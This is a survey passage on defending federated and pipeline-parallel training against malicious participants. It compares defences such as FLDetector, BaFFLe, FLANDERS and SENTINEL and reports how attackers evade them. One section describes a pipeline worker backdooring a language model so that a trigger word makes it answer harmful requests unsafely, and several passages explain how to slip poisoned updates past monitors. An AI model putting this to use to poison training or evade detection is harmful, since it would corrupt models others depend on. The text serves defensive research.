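A server can also use its records to identify and expel attackers. SafeguardSGD adds up each client's updates over a short and a long window and measures how far each total drifts from the other clients' totals. A steady attacker's total drifts further every round, while an honest client's fluctuations largely cancel out. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026) applies this method with windows of 10 and 30 rounds in a system whose clients take turns as server. Within one to three rounds, the method expelled clients that attacked openly. It can also detect attackers whose deviation in any single round is too small to notice.

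That system assumes that a malicious client is malicious throughout, which justifies expelling it permanently. It also assumes that each coordinator passes on the records honestly. Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanent removal risky, because a mistake excludes an honest client for the rest of training. The alternative in SafeguardSGD is to clear the list of suspects at the end of each window, but the results then depend heavily on the window's length.

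*FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a client's updates are consistent with its earlier ones. An honest client computes every update from the same data, so the server should be able to predict its next update from its last one and the change in the global model, using the same kind of approximation as FedRecover. If a client's last gradient for one weight was 0.30, the estimated curvature is 2 and the weight has since moved by −0.05, the server predicts 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. An update of 0.21 would be consistent with this prediction, but −0.40 would not. The server flags clients whose updates differ greatly from the predictions over several rounds.

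The method is designed for attacks by large numbers of malicious clients, and it does not compare clients with an honest majority in a single round. But it often fails when data are non-IID, as Khan and colleagues found on handwriting data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports the same problem and proposes identifying the attackers after training, using saved checkpoints and an input that the finished model gets wrong. Its method, FLForensics, identified them almost perfectly in all the paper's experiments, but it can be used only after the model has been poisoned and someone has noticed the error.

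### How attackers use the history

Both centred clipping and FLDetector rely on something an attacker can learn or imitate. The centre in centred clipping is the previous round's combined result. Clients receive the global model every round, so they can work out the centre from how the model has changed. Özfatura and colleagues showed that attackers who stay close to this centre escape clipping. The rule limits an update's distance from the centre but not its direction, so unclipped updates can still steer the model the wrong way. The corrupted result then becomes the next round's centre.

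The attack reduced accuracy by up to 33% in image classification, and also worked against the trimmed mean and a rule based on the geometric median. In one test with β = 0.9, the malicious updates had an average cosine of 0.77 with the centre, compared with 0.2 for the honest average. A server that looked for updates pointing in an unusual direction would have suspected the honest clients first. Momentum contributes to the problem by making the honest direction more predictable from round to round. However, the attackers in these tests could see all the honest clients' gradients, which few real attackers could do.

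Özfatura and colleagues proposed a version of centred clipping in which the server divides the clients into groups and clips their updates one group at a time, each time around a centre that depends on the earlier groups. Attackers cannot easily predict this centre, and the model remained accurate in the researchers' tests. But the server has to sort individual updates to form the groups. That appears to make this version incompatible with secure aggregation, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues had presented compatibility as an advantage of one-step centred clipping.

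FLDetector has a more basic weakness, which is that malicious clients can also send consistent updates. Xie and colleagues designed attackers whose updates are consistent throughout training. The attackers had no access to honest clients' data or updates and did not know which defence the server used. There were 240 fake clients and 1,200 genuine ones, and the server drew 10% of all clients in each round. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the final model got wrong.

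| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 75.3 | 34.8 | 90.0 |
| Median | 4.7 | 86.5 | 34.5 | 90.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 88.7 | 34.7 | 90.0 |
| Norm clipping | 2.3 | 90.3 | 35.0 | 90.0 |
| FLTrust | 3.4 | 88.7 | 34.8 | 88.8 |
| FLAME | 2.9 | 88.6 | 37.5 | 80.1 |
| FLDetector | 4.7 | 90.0 | 34.5 | 90.0 |

An error of 90% is no better than guessing on either task. FLDetector's error was about 90% or higher on all five datasets in the study. FLTrust's failure shows that having a clean reference in every round doesn't make up for ignoring earlier rounds, because each round's result can be nearly right while the remaining errors all point in the same direction. FLAME did better on a dataset of shopping records, where its error rose only from 12% to 28%.

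Xie and colleagues then tried a detector designed to catch this kind of consistency, and a slightly modified attack evaded it. Their threat model assumes the attacker can register hundreds of fake devices. Momentum already requires clients to register, which would make that much harder, but registration would not stop an attacker who had taken over hundreds of genuine clients.

### What has replaced these defences

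No single method has replaced robust aggregation, which Raj and colleagues still describe as a common defence in their 2026 survey. Other recent proposals keep a reputation for each client. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) warns that one such system assumes that malicious clients misbehave consistently, so clients that alternate between honest and malicious behaviour may evade it.

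*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) tries to handle changing attackers with a program that learns when to raise or lower each client's trust score as evidence builds up. With ten clients on CIFAR-10, backdoors still succeeded 41% of the time. The system scored 0.53 at telling malicious clients from honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Palit presents the design as suitable for secure aggregation, but it uses the direction and length of each client's update, which secure aggregation would hide.

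Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) argue in *FedSECA* that clipping fails because it shrinks a malicious update without correcting its direction. In their method, clients vote on whether each weight should go up or down. A client's vote counts for more if its update agrees in sign with those of most other clients. The server combines only the values that match the outcome. FedSECA was more robust than ten other rules across seven attacks, but it needs an honest majority. The vote uses only the current round's updates, so the lower bound for memoryless rules still applies unless the clients add momentum.

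Two defences from 2025 judge clients using the server's own data instead of relying on the clients' past behaviour. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, the server tests the clients' models on a trusted dataset and combines only the most promising ones. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* has the server generate its test data, because existing detectors often mistake honest clients for malicious ones. The first defence relies on the server's data being clean, and the second on the generated data being realistic.

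## Which defences must assume that the first rounds were clean?

In defences that rely on past rounds, the server learns what normal training looks like, then rejects whatever departs from it. If attackers took part in those rounds, the server counts their behaviour as normal.

Suppose a server scores each update by how well its direction agrees with the others, and rejects any update whose score is more than three standard deviations from the average (all numbers are invented). Honest scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and attackers score 0.50. A server that learned the average and standard deviation from honest clients alone accepts scores from 0.65 to 0.95, so it rejects the attackers. If a fifth of the clients are attackers while the server is learning, the average falls to 0.74 and the standard deviation rises to 0.13. The attackers are then less than two standard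 deviations from the average, so the server accepts them.

GShield explicitly requires an opening period without attackers. BaFFLe needs clean rounds just before it starts. FLANDERS needs a first round that an ordinary robust aggregation rule can handle, and SafeFL needs an honest majority throughout the first 25 or 30 rounds.

### GShield: an opening without attackers

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, designed a defence against clients that relabel one class of examples as another. Training begins with a safe phase, in which the server assumes that every client is honest. In each round of this phase, the server does the following:

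1. It takes the part of each update that belongs to the network's last layer and computes the cosines between clients.
2. It divides the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger, denser one.
3. It combines only the updates in that cluster, and records the mean and standard deviation of their similarity scores.

At the end of the phase, the server averages these figures to get a single mean μ and standard deviation σ. From then on it accepts client i only if

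|s_i − μ| / σ ≤ z

where s_i is the client's similarity score and z is a fixed limit.

The clustering gives some protection if the assumption is false, because a small group of attackers may end up in the discarded cluster. But the server always forms two clusters, so it discards some clients in every safe round even when all of them are honest.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield on non-IID data with 50 clients, half of whom took part in each round. They added malicious clients only after the safe phase, so they did not test what happens when the assumption fails. The table gives the percentage recall for the attacked class when a quarter of the clients were malicious. The last column gives the best result among four other defences, which had the same attack-free opening rounds.

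| Dataset | GShield, 5 safe rounds | GShield, 10 safe rounds | GShield, 15 safe rounds | Best other defence, 5 safe rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 76.8 | 75.2 | 62.3 | 0.2 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 83.7 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 59.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 88.8 |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.9 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 87.3 |

Extending GShield's safe phase from 5 to 15 rounds raised recall on two datasets and lowered it on the other two. Five clean rounds may therefore be enough, which would make the assumption easier to meet. But these runs lasted only 50 or 100 rounds, and GShield never revises μ and σ after the safe phase. Agreement between honest updates changes as a model trains, so a baseline from the first few rounds would probably go out of date in a run of several thousand rounds.

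GShield needs no clean extra data, as Sameera and colleagues say, but its clients must be clean for the first rounds. A group of hospitals could arrange this by letting the founding members train alone for five rounds before admitting anyone else. An open system has no such founding group. SENTINEL, a defence for models split across many computers, also relies on a trusted warm-up.

### BaFFLe: voting against recent models

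In BaFFLe, clients test each new global model by comparing it with earlier models that the server has accepted. Each round works as follows:

1. The server picks ten clients at random and sends them the new global model and the last ℓ + 1 accepted models.
2. Each client runs all the models on its own data. For every class, it measures how often a model misses examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it. It then calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, each change consists of 20 numbers.
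3. The client checks whether the newest change is an outlier, meaning that it lies unusually far from the most similar earlier changes. If it is more of an outlier than recent accepted changes were on average, the client votes to reject the model.
4. If at least q clients vote to reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

The idea is that an honest round changes each class's error rate only slightly, while a new backdoor tends to cause extra mistakes in one or two classes. In Andreina and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. No honest voter had pictures of this kind, so voters could detect the backdoor only through its side effects on other pictures.

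Malicious clients can also vote. Andreina and colleagues calculate that if half of the honest voters misjudge a model, the scheme can tolerate at most three malicious voters out of ten, a stricter condition than the honest majority they otherwise require.

The first experiment on BaFFLe gave the defence a very clean history. It started with a model trained for 10,000 rounds without attacks, ran 20 more clean rounds to collect reference models, and then introduced three attacks. With ℓ = 20 and q = 5, the voting clients caught every attack and rejected fewer than 5% of honest models. Detection depended on the amount of history, as the clients missed every attack on handwritten characters with ℓ = 10 and between 20% and 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ = 30.

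Andreina and colleagues then tested what happens when the early rounds are not clean by training a model from scratch and planting backdoors in rounds 100 and 300, before switching on the defence. Their paper gives the start of the defence as round 500 in some places and round 530 in another, and the number of later attacks as either 10 or 12. BaFFLe caught all but one of the later attacks, missing one on the handwriting dataset. The two early backdoors did little lasting harm because the model was still early in training and soon lost them, within a single round on CIFAR-10.

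This experiment tested the assumption only in part. If clients compare each new model with the last 21, the reference models at round 500 come from about round 480 onwards. The last early attack was in round 300, so none of them came from a poisoned round. The result shows that BaFFLe can work after earlier poisoning has faded, but not that it works if an attacker is active right until the defence starts.

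Starting the defence sooner would make clients reject good models and slow training down, because honest training also changes the error rates sharply in the early rounds.

### FLANDERS: forecasting each client's next model

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, propose FLANDERS, which forecasts the model that each client will send next. Like FLDetector, it relies on honest clients being more predictable than malicious ones. The server arranges the clients' models in a matrix Θ, with one column for each client and one row for each weight, and assumes that

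Θ_t ≈ A Θ_(t−1) B

Here Θ_t holds the models from round t. The matrix A describes how the weights influence one another from one round to the next, and B does the same for the clients. The server fits A and B to the last few rounds. Each client's anomaly score is the squared distance between the model it sent and the forecast. The server combines the models of the k clients with the lowest scores.

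Gabrielli and colleagues illustrate the problem of the first rounds with an example in which the server selects four of ten clients each round. Client 3 is malicious from the start.

- **Round 1.** The server selects clients 2, 3, 7 and 9. It has no history, so it cannot forecast anything. If it simply averages the four models, client 3 corrupts the global model.
- **Round 2.** The server selects clients 1, 3, 6 and 9. It can forecast the models of clients 3 and 9, but the forecast for client 3 rests on a poisoned model. If client 3 sends something similar again, its score may be low enough to pass.
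- **Round 3.** The server selects clients 2, 3, 4 and 5. If it caught client 3 in round 2, it has replaced that client's entry in the record with the global model, so the poison does not affect the next forecast.

Gabrielli and colleagues suggest using a robust rule such as the trimmed mean or Krum in round 1, when no forecasts exist. Their pseudocode, however, gives plain averaging as the example rule for that round.

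Clients without a recent history are a continuing problem, known as cold start. FLANDERS scores such a client by the distance between its model and the current global model, which is the length of its update. A client that took part in round 1 but missed round 2 counts as a cold start in round 3, because the forecast uses only the previous round. This fallback penalises honest newcomers early in training, when honest updates are long, and it lets through short malicious updates.

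If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, only about one of those ten also took part in the previous round, so FLANDERS's forecast covers very few of them. Gabrielli and colleagues accept that with thousands of clients FLANDERS becomes a heuristic similar to Krum, and they recommend it for smaller groups. In their main tests, all 100 clients took part in every round.

In those tests, with 80% of the clients malicious, FLANDERS identified every attacker on four image datasets. Combined with plain averaging, it kept accuracy on MNIST between 75% and 84%, compared with 11% to 21% without it. No robust rule that needs an honest majority could have protected the first round under those conditions, so it matters when the attacks began. The paper gives the start as round 1 in its text but as round 3 in the caption of a graph for the 80% case. If the attacks began in round 3, the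 server had two clean rounds, exactly the amount of history it used to fit the forecast.

The tests were also easier than the example of client 3 because Gabrielli and colleagues chose the malicious clients again in every round. When 20% of clients were malicious, about four in five attackers had behaved honestly in the previous round, so their sudden change was easy to spot. The reported precision and recall are also identical in every test, which normally happens only if the server flags exactly as many clients as are malicious. The server therefore seems to have known how many to reject, although the paper presents FLANDERS as not needing that number.

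An attacker who can reproduce the forecast can use it against the defence. To save computation, FLANDERS forecasts from a random sample of 500 weights. When attackers knew which weights the server had sampled, they submitted the forecast values. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 10% with FLANDERS and 25% with plain averaging alone. When the attackers had to guess the sample, FLANDERS made little difference to accuracy with plain averaging and raised it from 41% to 47% with Multi-Krum.

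### SafeFL: test data made from the early models

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* argues that a server can rarely obtain a root dataset that resembles the clients' data. Its defence, SafeFL, constructs test data from the path that the global model takes early in training:

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, depending on the dataset, the server groups the clients' models into clusters. It combines only the models in the largest cluster and saves each resulting global model.
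2. The server creates 100 artificial examples. It picks one of the saved models at random, trains it on these examples for 15 steps and compares the result with the global model saved 15 rounds later. It then adjusts the examples to bring the two closer together, and repeats this 5,000 to 10,000 times.
3. In every later round, the server measures each client's loss on the artificial examples. One version of SafeFL rejects clients whose loss is above the median. The other groups the losses into clusters and keeps the largest.

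In symbols, the second step looks for inputs X and labels Y that minimise

‖ŵ − w^(α+15)‖²

where ŵ is the result of training the saved model w^α on X and Y. The examples need not look like real data. They only have to push a model in the direction in which honest training pushed it.

SafeFL allows attackers in the early rounds but assumes that honest models form the largest cluster in each of them. This is a stronger condition than an honest majority. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and send nearly identical models, while the 70 honest clients split into groups of 25, 25 and 20 because their data differ, the largest cluster consists entirely of attackers. The saved models would then follow the attackers' path, and the artificial examples would make malicious models look good. The server builds these examples only once, so the mistake would affect the rest of training.

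Of the four defences, SafeFL had the most direct test of a poisoned start. Malicious clients made up 30% of the total and attacked in every round. SafeFL's clustering version classified at least 94% of clients correctly in all 30 combinations of six attacks and five datasets, while FLTrust classified between 70% and 92% correctly. The data were moderately non-IID, and all clients took part in every round, so random sampling could never give the attackers a majority.

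The detection figures for the median version do not match its description. If every client is honest, a rule that rejects about half of them in each round should classify only about half correctly, yet the paper reports 94% on CIFAR-10. This is a reason to treat the other detection figures with some caution too.

### When small misses add up

Even if the early rounds were clean, the reference can become unreliable later. Many systems never finish training because new data keep arriving. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem in such systems that it calls backdoor leakage. A defence may block most malicious updates in every round, but the few it misses accumulate until the backdoor works.

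Suppose that 50 clients take part in each round, 3% of them are malicious, and a filter stops 99% of the malicious updates. On average, three get through in 200 rounds, and honest training might well undo their effect, but 180 get through in 12,000 rounds.

Wang and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier for 12,000 rounds with 3% malicious clients. The defences they tested were clipping, random noise, a rule based on the geometric median, and two versions of a statistical filter called SPECTRE. The attack success rate eventually approached 100% against all of them. With 15% malicious clients, it reached 99% or more after 1,200 rounds.

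None of these defences used earlier rounds as a reference, so leakage is a general problem. It should be worse for a defence like BaFFLe, because every poisoned model it accepts also becomes part of the reference for judging the next one. No experiment has tested this directly. BaFFLe's test with early attacks covered 800 rounds, SafeFL's longest run lasted 2,000, and the main tests of GShield and FLANDERS lasted 100 or fewer.

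A moving reference can also let attackers lower a model's quality gradually. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) studied models that clients train to withstand inputs altered to fool them. Among other checks, the server accepts a new global model only if its accuracy scores on clean held-out data are at least 90% of the previous round's. A model's accuracy could fall from 98% to 58% over five rounds and still pass that check each time.

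Zizzo and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that attackers cannot coordinate over several rounds to gradually degrade the model. Their set-up makes that assumption doubtful, because 35% of the 500 clients were malicious and five clients were drawn per round, so attackers would form a majority in almost one round in four. A server with clean test data could compare each model's score with the best earlier score instead of the latest one, though this would still not reveal a backdoor.

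Wang and colleagues deal with leakage by training two models. The backbone model learns from all clients, including malicious ones, and is expected to contain the backdoor. Once the server has identified the attacker's target label, it uses that label to help identify suspicious clients. The server then trains a second model, the shadow model, from new random weights on the remaining clients' updates, and stops before this model learns the backdoor. The finished system classifies each input with the backbone first. If the result is the attacker's label, the system uses the shadow model's prediction as the final one.

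Early stopping works only if few attackers remain after filtering. With 3% malicious clients, the digit classifier reached 99% accuracy while the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time. With 25%, the model learned the backdoor before the main task. Combining the filter with early stopping kept the attack success rate at 5% or below on digits, even with 45% malicious clients, and at 19% or below on CIFAR-10.

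This method avoids trusting any early model, but it makes other assumptions. The server must know the attacker's target label and an upper limit on the share of malicious clients. Each client must also send the server a summary of how the backbone represents that client's examples of the target label. When clients with non-IID data summarised all their examples together instead, the attack succeeded at least 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues also assume that malicious clients corrupt only their data and otherwise run the training program correctly, perhaps because trusted hardware forces them to. The server must also train a new shadow model whenever the data for the target label change noticeably.

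### Ways to avoid trusting the early rounds

The easiest option, which Gabrielli and colleagues recommend, is to use a robust aggregation rule until there is enough history for a better defence. The server then depends on an honest majority in each of those rounds. Small malicious shifts have little time to add up in ten rounds, but the defence that takes over will start from the shifted model.

A defence that uses a root dataset, such as FLTrust, does not need any history from earlier rounds, provided that the server can obtain suitable examples. SafeFL does not need these examples, but it depends on the honest clients' early models staying close together.

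Starting the defence late, as BaFFLe does, requires no extra data and no early filtering. The model is unprotected until the defence starts, which took about 500 rounds in Andreina and colleagues' test. The defence also assumes that early poison fades and that nobody attacks while the server collects its reference models. The server could apply a robust rule during the wait, but most such rules would break BaFFLe's compatibility with secure aggregation.

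The server can also start from a checkpoint, a saved model that it has good reason to trust. The 10,000 clean rounds in BaFFLe's first experiment come closest to this. The server still has to assume that the checkpoint was trained under trustworthy conditions, either in an earlier run or by an outside supplier. A single checkpoint also does not show how much a model normally changes from round to round, and BaFFLe needed another 20 clean rounds to learn that. In continual training, the checkpoint becomes outdated as the data change. The server must then replace it with a newer model, and needs a way to establish that this model is clean.

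## What must be trusted when one model is split across strangers' computers?

A federated client trains a copy of the whole model. But large language models often need more memory than a volunteer's graphics card has, so some projects split the network into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and give each machine one stage. This arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, changes what a dishonest machine can corrupt and what a defender can compare.

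### Passing values along instead of averaging them

Each training step runs through the stages twice. In the forward pass, the first stage turns a batch of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and sends them to the second stage. The second stage computes its own activations from these, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. In the backward pass, each stage receives an activation gradient, which gives how quickly the loss would change with each value the stage sent. The stage uses it to calculate the gradient for its own weights, then sends an activation gradient to the stage before it.

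Projects usually run several copies of every stage to process many batches at once. Pluralis-8B, the 8.6-billion-parameter model in *Agora*, had seven stages, and one of the middle stages had 16 machines, or workers. Copies of the same stage average their weights from time to time, and a rule such as Krum can protect the averaging.

Aggregation rules such as the median cannot protect the activations. If one worker processes a recipe and another a news report, they may produce 0.2 and 0.8 for the same activation, and both can be correct. The next stage needs each input's own value, so the median, 0.5, would be wrong for both.

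### How honest machines come to look guilty

An honest worker that receives corrupted activations will produce corrupted output, so it can be flagged for another worker's attack. Suppose each stage triples any error it receives, and a checker after each stage flags errors above 0.5. If a malicious worker in stage 2 adds an error of 0.2, the checker misses it. The honest worker in stage 3 then outputs an error of 0.6 and is flagged instead. Corrupted activation gradients cause the same problem in the backward pass.

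The surest defence is to give every task to two workers and compare the results, but this halves the speed. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) report a drop from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second for one of their set-ups. Checking a random sample of tasks takes less computation, but they found that some attacks damage training within a few steps, before a sample is likely to catch them.

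### How SENTINEL checks the messages

The defence that Dolatabadi and colleagues propose does not repeat any work. It looks for messages that differ too much from what a stage normally sends:

1. **Verifiers.** Trusted machines sit between the stages and relay every message.
2. **Warm-up.** Only honest workers take part at first, for 1,000 steps in the main tests. The verifiers use this period to learn what normal messages look like.
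3. **Running average.** For each stage, a verifier keeps an average m of the activations, and a similar one of the activation gradients. At step t, m_t = β m_(t−1) + (1 − β) × (mean of the workers' accepted activations). The setting β is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for activation gradients.
4. **Distances.** The verifier compares each new message with the running average in four ways. It measures the mean absolute difference, the squared distance after rescaling both to the same mean and spread, and the share of values whose signs disagree. The fourth measure, the sliced Wasserstein distance, compares how the values are distributed along random directions.
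5. **Threshold.** For each measure, the verifier takes the quartiles q₁, q₂ and q₃ of the distances it accepted over the last 100 steps. It flags a message with distance Γ if |Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁) on any of the four measures.
6. **Violation counter.** Each flag adds one to the worker's count, and five violations lead to a ban. A distance 100 times over the limit brings an immediate ban. After 100 clean steps in a row, the count falls by one.

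If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 and k is 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.55 and 1.45. It adjusts k so that fewer than about 1% of past honest messages would fall outside the limits.

Step 3 uses the same formula as worker momentum, but with a single running average for the whole stage. In one test, when Dolatabadi and colleagues compared messages only with the current step's average, SENTINEL caught every attacker, but just 23% of the workers it flagged were malicious. With the running average, it flagged every attacker and no honest workers.

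When a verifier flags a message, it tells later verifiers to ignore anomalies in that batch so that honest workers aren't blamed for them. In the backward pass, the verifiers send the affected workers the stored average gradient in place of the real one. This protection works only if the first bad message exceeds the limit. In the example with the tripling errors, it did not, so the honest worker in stage 3 would still be blamed.

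Sometimes the messages of honest workers change together because the model or the data has changed. For this reason, if a verifier flags more than half of a stage's workers in the same step, it treats the change as natural and drops the flags for that step. In a stage of eight workers, flags on three attackers and two honest workers would be enough to trigger this exception.

### What SENTINEL takes for granted

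The verifiers have to be honest because they see every message and can replace it. In SWARM, an existing system for pipeline training over the internet, machines called trainers already relay the messages, and the operator can turn them into verifiers. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a trainer costs $0.15 an hour to rent and a worker $1.21, so an operator could afford to run all the trainers itself.

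Honest workers must also hold the first and last layers, which handle the training text and compute the loss. Averaging weights within a stage needs its own defence. When Dolatabadi and colleagues added Krum for this purpose, SENTINEL still caught 81% of the attackers in a test with several kinds of attack.

Fewer than half of the workers in each stage may be malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment achieves this in every stage, with probability at least 1 − ε, if the number of malicious workers is no more than

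dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages and d the number of workers in each. With 16 stages of 100 workers and a 1% risk of failure, the formula allows 492 malicious workers out of 1,600, or 31%. For the 16 stages of eight workers in their main experiment, the result is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee at that level of risk. If 32 of those 128 workers were malicious and the operator placed them at random, at least one stage would lack an honest majority more than 80% of the time. The experiment avoided this by putting exactly two malicious workers in each stage.

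Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that a warm-up with only honest workers is compatible with open training, because projects commonly start in a controlled environment and admit the public once training is stable. In their example, an operator begins training a 40-layer model on 40 machines of its own. It then adds seven more copies of the pipeline, for a total of 320 workers, and owns 12.5% of them. They also argue that the operator needs at least one reliable worker in every stage anyway, in case volunteers leave.

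A clean start is easier to justify here than in federated learning, because the volunteers hold no private data and the operator can run the warm-up alone. But with one copy of the pipeline instead of eight, each warm-up step would take about eight times as long, so 1,000 of them would take about as long as 8,000 later steps. The operator must also own enough hardware to hold the entire model, which rules out a project made up solely of small volunteers.

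The warm-up also delays detection until the most erratic part of training is over. When Dolatabadi and colleagues started detection earlier, SENTINEL still caught most attackers but also flagged many honest workers, and its precision became stable only after about 1,000 steps. They did not test a warm-up that included attackers.

### Which attacks it caught

The main experiment trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. A quarter of the workers were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at any one time. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82. The table gives selected results.

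| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of zero | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations replaced by subtle noise | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Activation gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Activation gradients replaced by subtle noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
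| Activation gradients with every sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Activation gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL stopped all the attacks that would have wrecked the model, usually within about seven steps. It missed every attacker who only changed the signs of activation gradients, whether 1%, 10%, 30% or all of them. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider this acceptable because undetected attacks do limited harm. But the harm was still noticeable, since a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means about 19% higher perplexity.

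Their theory supports a limit of this kind. If τ is the detection threshold, L measures how strongly the distance reacts to a change in the message, and γ is the share of malicious workers in the stage, an undetected worker can change a message by at most

τ / (L(1 + γ))

Training then ends in a region around a solution, and the region's size is proportional to τ. The proof assumes a fixed threshold, but SENTINEL continually adjusts its threshold.

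SENTINEL performed worse in harder tests. With 37.5% of workers malicious and several attacks at once, it caught 87% to 92% of the attackers, and 8% to 18% of the workers it flagged were honest. The final loss stayed close to that of an unattacked model. In the test with the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, it caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67.

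On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the detection method missed every attacker who added random noise to activations. It caught every attacker who sent old activations, but five of the eight workers it flagged in that test were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues had not tuned its settings for this model.

In another test, SENTINEL caught all the attackers who knew the method, kept their own running averages and sent messages that drifted gradually away from those averages. Coordination was a greater problem, as false alarms rose sharply once more than 60% of the malicious workers acted together.

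### A backdoor from a single stage

All these attacks try to disrupt training. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a worker in the middle of a pipeline can instead plant a backdoor, even though it never sees the text going in or coming out. They split a language model with 1 billion parameters into four stages, gave the attacker control of the second, and fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance.

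A separate safety model classified the answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. Adding the trigger word reduced the share of safe answers from 80% to 6%. The model learned its financial task almost as well as without the attack, so the validation loss did not reveal the backdoor. After a final round of safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests. The same training removed the backdoor created by a cruder version of the attack.

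SENTINEL's tests do not cover this kind of attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats they leave to others, and their theorem gives little assurance against them, because a backdoor can work while the loss stays normal. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, each stage had only one machine, so the attacker was its entire stage and SENTINEL's majority assumption would have failed. Nobody appears to have tested whether SENTINEL would detect such a backdoor in a stage with many honest workers. Averaging the attacker's weights with those of the honest workers might dilute the backdoor, unless the attacker scaled up its changes, as in model replacement.

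Ersoy and colleagues tested no defences, and their attacker knew the original model and which layers it held. The original model is easy to know if it is openly available. An attacker who did not know which layers it held could prepare for each possible stage, but this would take more work.

Research on related arrangements has only partly filled this gap. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers systems in which participants exchange whole models without a server, and notes that existing defences for them mostly target general sabotage.

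Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, study a model owner who delegates training to outside providers. They report that rechecking about 10% of the steps suppressed backdoors considerably without making the model less useful. Random checks may therefore work better against slow backdoors than against the sudden sabotage that worried Dolatabadi and colleagues. But the method also relies on honest training to weaken the backdoor, which some backdoors resist.

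### How public runs dealt with strangers

Some public runs avoided the problem by admitting only approved participants. According to *Covenant-72B*, these include INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion. But at least three runs reported in 2025 and 2026 admitted strangers.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe the earliest of the three in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters with no control over who registered or what hardware contributors used, and paid contributors according to the value of their work. The Covenant run later used the same checking system, Gauntlet.

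In both runs, each participant returned an update for the whole model, so a checker called the validator could test each update separately. The validator first confirmed that participants were online and up to date. For a sample of them, it then measured the loss on a small batch of text before and after applying the participant's update. In the Covenant run, it did this with both text assigned to the participant and other text. If an update lowered the loss by 0.005 on the assigned text but by 0.007 on the other text, the participant received a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work or skipped its own.

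The validator kept a ranking over time and chose which updates to combine. The system rescaled the updates relative to their median length before averaging them, so no participant could dominate by sending a huge one. These checks make free-riding and crude sabotage harder, but they would probably miss a backdoor, as would other tests on ordinary text. They also require everyone to trust the validator.

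Pluralis-8B is the only pipeline run of the three. Pluralis Research, the company behind SENTINEL, ran it in May and June 2026 and did not personally know many of the 176 people and groups who supplied machines. As Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend, the company used its own machines for the first 5,000 of 60,000 training steps. Because the recommendation and the run come from the same company, the run is not independent evidence that the practice is common.

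| Run | What a participant handled | Who could join | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidin and colleagues' run, 1.2 billion parameters | The whole model | Anyone | Availability checks; loss before and after each tested update |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion | The whole model | Anyone with at least eight high-end processors | The same, plus comparison of assigned and other text; limits on update size |
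| Pluralis-8B, 8.6 billion | One middle stage | Anyone with a suitable graphics card and connection, up to 60 machines at a time | Checks on entry; company machines in every stage; private first and last stages |

Before admitting a machine, Pluralis checked its memory and connection, whether other machines could reach it, who was responsible for it and whether it ran an unmodified copy of the training program. Pluralis gave each admitted machine a short-lived signed credential, and could remove a participant by refusing to renew it. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in. The company turned away 99.98% of all requests, mostly because the run was full, so this figure doesn't show how strict the vetting was.

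Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, as SENTINEL requires, along with four machines in each middle stage. In the middle stage with 16 workers, attackers would have needed to control eight of the 12 outside machines to prevent an honest majority. Only Pluralis's machines did the averaging, but they used an ordinary weighted average, which Blanchard and colleagues proved a single dishonest participant can control.

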